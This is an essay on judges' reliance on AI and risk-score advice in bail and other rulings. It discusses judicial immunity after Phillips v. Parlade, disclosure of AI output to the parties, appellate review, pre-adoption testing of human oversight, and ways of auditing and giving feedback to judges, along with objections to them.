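In the United States, a defendant jailed by a judge who relied on wrong advice normally can't sue the judge, and this seems to hold even if the judge did no thinking at all. On 12 August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which T. Matthew Phillips accused a state judge, Mari Parlade, of leaving a decision entirely to AI. The case arose from a divorce. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of Phillips's motions together in August 2023 because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips replied that the heading was there but not in capital letters, and he took this as proof that software had read the motions instead of the judge.

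The court rejected Phillips's argument that a judge who delegates an entire decision has not performed a judicial act and so loses immunity. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that immunity covers even malicious acts, unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction or the act was not judicial in nature. Whether an act is judicial depends on factors such as whether judges normally perform it and whether it concerned a case before that judge. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is plainly a judicial act, however the judge arrived at the ruling.

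The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the accusation. The court also did not decide whether such use would be lawful, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. The ruling concerns damages and does not affect other remedies.

In the model, immunity removes the same kind of blame from both mistakes, so by itself it doesn't make the judge more likely to follow the advice. But it makes small burdens matter more. If a duty to explain overrides adds a burden of 0.1, the threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when blame for either mistake is 1, and to 0.75 when blame is only 0.2.

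Abolishing judges' immunity from lawsuits would probably make their reliance on AI advice worse. The family of someone killed by a released defendant could point to a definite harm, while a detained defendant would have to prove how they would have behaved if released. Judges would therefore have another reason to fear mistaken releases, and following advice to detain would look like the safest defence in court.

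That leaves appeal, which Yona says immunity is meant to push people towards. An appeal can correct over-reliance on AI only if the losing side knows or can guess that the court used it. Phillips had to infer AI use from a missed heading, but a hurried clerk skimming for capital letters could have missed it too.

Giving the parties the AI's output is far more useful than a notice that the judge "used AI", which gives them little to act on. In Dane County the PSA printout went to both lawyers, who could point out a mistake in it before the decision. A defence lawyer can also object when a judge is about to ignore a sound low score, so disclosing the output may reduce both undue reliance on AI advice and undue rejection of it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes some way in this direction by letting people ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions that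 significantly affect them.

Judges have a fair objection to unlimited disclosure. They have long tested arguments in private with their law clerks, and a judge who does the same with a chatbot might stop if the parties could read the exchange. A sensible rule would require disclosure to the parties when software supplies material about the case, such as a risk score, a summary of evidence or a list of precedents, but not when it only helps with wording.

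Appeals courts can also shift the threshold by how they review decisions. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), an early New Jersey appeal, the state challenged a refusal to detain a defendant. The court considered, among other questions, how closely to review such decisions and how much weight to give a juvenile record, which is relevant information that the judge has but the risk scores leave out. In 2018 New Jersey's Supreme Court settled on review for abuse of discretion, which leaves the trial judge a good deal of room.

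If an appeals court instead presumed that every recommendation was right, it would rarely reverse judges who followed the advice and would often reverse those who overrode it, so $b_f$ would fall and $b_o$ would rise. If it treated every decision that matched the software as suspect, it would encourage judges to override for show. An appeals court avoids both problems by applying the same standard to a judge's reasons whether the judge followed or overrode the advice.

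### Testing oversight before a court adopts a tool

Appeals deal with one decision at a time, after the harm has occurred. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would put the main check much earlier. He surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then cause harm themselves by making flawed tools seem safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

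Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. If no evidence exists, the agency must produce it by testing people and the algorithm together. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the tool only with approval. After adoption, the agency tracks how often people override the tool and with what results.

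Dane County's experience shows why Green's proposal is appealing and how demanding it is. The county ran the kind of trial Green has in mind, but gave the PSA to every commissioner before the results arrived. Under his proposal, it would have had to wait for the results, and a county board would then have had to decide whether a tool with no detectable benefit or harm was good enough to use.

The trial's design can also skew its results. Raji and Liu argue that design choices, such as how many of a judge's cases come with advice, affect how strongly the judge responds to it. An agency that wants approval could pick a design that makes judges look attentive. Someone other than the agency or the vendor should therefore set the main features of the trial in advance.

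A more basic difficulty is that the proposal requires a court to prove that oversight works, but not that unaided judges decide well. If the court can't prove it, judges carry on without the tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, that would have left decisions to the judges, who were the less accurate predictors. A fairer test would compare judges with the advice, judges without it and the advice alone, and let the agency choose the best using a stated weighting of the two types of error. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Years of public objections left Pennsylvania with a sentencing tool that judges hardly used.

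Johann Laux, who co-wrote the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act, builds on Green's proposal with an idea from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the division of powers. Laux would apply this idea to human overseers, with rules that assume they may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives.

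He derives six principles from this. Two of them, justification and transparency, largely overlap with Green's scheme. The others are fixed terms for auditors, group decisions, limits on each institution's powers, and ways for affected people to challenge the result. Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. For example, rotating auditors makes it harder for a vendor to win them over, but an auditor who leaves after two years takes their experience with them.

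Having a panel of judges decide serious cases could reduce errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority is right in 78% of cases. Two judges can't outvote a mistake, which is why Laux doubts that the AI Act's requirement for two people to confirm certain biometric identifications will improve accuracy much. Independence is difficult to achieve, because three judges who have all read the same misleading summary may make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look more convincing. A panel would do better if at least one member read the file without the AI's advice.

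Laux's principles deal with incentives more convincingly than with skill, as he more or less concedes. An independent auditor can stop a court from hiding bad results, but can't tell a judge which recommendation is wrong at the time she has to decide.

### Checking how judges use the advice

Once a tool is in use, auditing only overrides has the same flaw as requiring judges to explain only overrides, although overrides are the obvious thing to monitor because a court can count them. Suppose judges follow the advice in 800 cases, wrongly in 80 of them, and override it in 200, wrongly in 60. Reviewers who read all 200 overrides can find the 60 cases of under-reliance but none of the 80 cases of over-reliance. Judges will also notice that reviewers read their files only when they disagree with the tool. If reviewers instead read a random 100 cases from each group, they still read 200 cases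 but should find about 10 mistakes among the followed recommendations and 30 among the overrides.

The reviewers should decide each case from the file before they learn what the tool recommended, what the judge did or how the case turned out. Otherwise they will tend to see every release that ended in a crime as careless. They also need to know who asked for a departure from the recommendation. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (2021) used a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts to map both prosecutors' requests for departures and judges' departures. Courtroom observers can record that a prosecutor raised a new threat to a witness, which an override count would leave out.

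Courts could test how often judges catch errors in AI advice by planting errors in training exercises, much as airports test security staff by occasionally showing them fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens. The exercises could use closed cases or practice drafts containing an invented quotation. Courts can't plant errors in real cases, because one might send someone to jail. The exercises also need correct advice, or a judge who rejects everything would get full marks. The share of errors should be realistic, because Raji and Liu's argument implies that judges who see the system fail in half of the exercises may trust it too little when they return to real cases.

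A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one judge catches errors. A judge who catches 15 of 20 planted errors scores 75%, but the judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Such tests would be more reliable for finding the kinds of error that nearly everyone misses.

Bail judges seldom learn systematically how their decisions turned out. A court could send each judge a confidential summary, but listing only the released defendants who were arrested again would make matters worse, because the list would contain only mistakes of leniency. The summary should also cover detention. It might show that colleagues released most people with the same scores as those the judge had detained, and that nine in ten of those released came back to court. It could also point out a habit, such as detaining people because of an out-of-state address.

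Chance limits what such a summary can show about an individual judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, the average judge decided about 610 cases in three and a half years and released roughly 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, luck alone can move a judge's rate by about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the judges' average shortfall of 2.4 points against the algorithm. Such a noisy figure can give a judge reason to reconsider a habit, but it is a poor basis for discipline.

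Angelova and colleagues found that roughly one judge in ten beat the algorithm in their study. A court might let such judges override freely and require the rest to get a second opinion first, but the better judges are hard to identify. Suppose 10 of 100 judges are truly better than the algorithm, and a test passes 80% of them and 20% of the others. It would pass 8 better judges and 18 worse ones, so more than two-thirds of the judges allowed to override freely would be worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% if all 100 were allowed to. A more accurate test would need more cases from each judge, and new judges have none.

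### Objections to monitoring judges

Judges have good reasons to resist these measures, starting with their independence. A judge who knows that the court administration counts disagreements with its software may stop disagreeing. Immigration officers at ICE, whose supervisors could reverse a release, almost never rejected advice to detain. A primer from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago describes judicial independence and democratic accountability as competing goods, and warns that evidence can't fully settle the conflict between them.

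Monitoring can respect judicial independence if it measures accuracy instead of agreement with the AI, and if judges run it themselves. They should also keep the results from anyone who decides on promotion or reappointment, given how New York's appeals judges voted when their own jobs were at stake. Independence protects judges from pressure over how to decide, but it gives them no right to avoid learning how their earlier decisions turned out. The weakness in this argument is that confidential results can leak, and where judges are elected, an opponent could use them in a campaign.

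A stronger objection to giving more skilled judges more discretion is that it would treat defendants unequally. Two defendants with identical records could come before two judges on the same day, one free to reject advice to detain and the other obliged to consult a colleague first. Outcomes already depend on the judge, since some release far more people than others, but here the court would be writing that difference into the rules. It could apply the same rule to defendants in the same position by tying the freedom to the case instead of the judge. Any judge might then override the tool without a second opinion where it is known to be weak, for instance when two people share a name.

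France has gone furthest to protect judges from being compared. A March 2019 law forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, and offenders face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting the legislature's concern that profiles of individual judges could expose them to pressure or help litigants shop for a favourable court.

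Those dangers are real, and an algorithm adds to them, because a public list of judges ranked by "errors against the tool" would be easy to produce and misread. But the ban also blocks useful research. The study of the mid-Atlantic city depended on linking each decision to the judge who made it, although its readers didn't need the judges' names. France's rule targets the reuse of published decisions, so it seems to let a court give its own judges private feedback. Outsiders would then have to rely on the court's own account of the results. A narrower rule could let approved researchers work with coded identities and publish only group figures, much as medical researchers do with patients' records.
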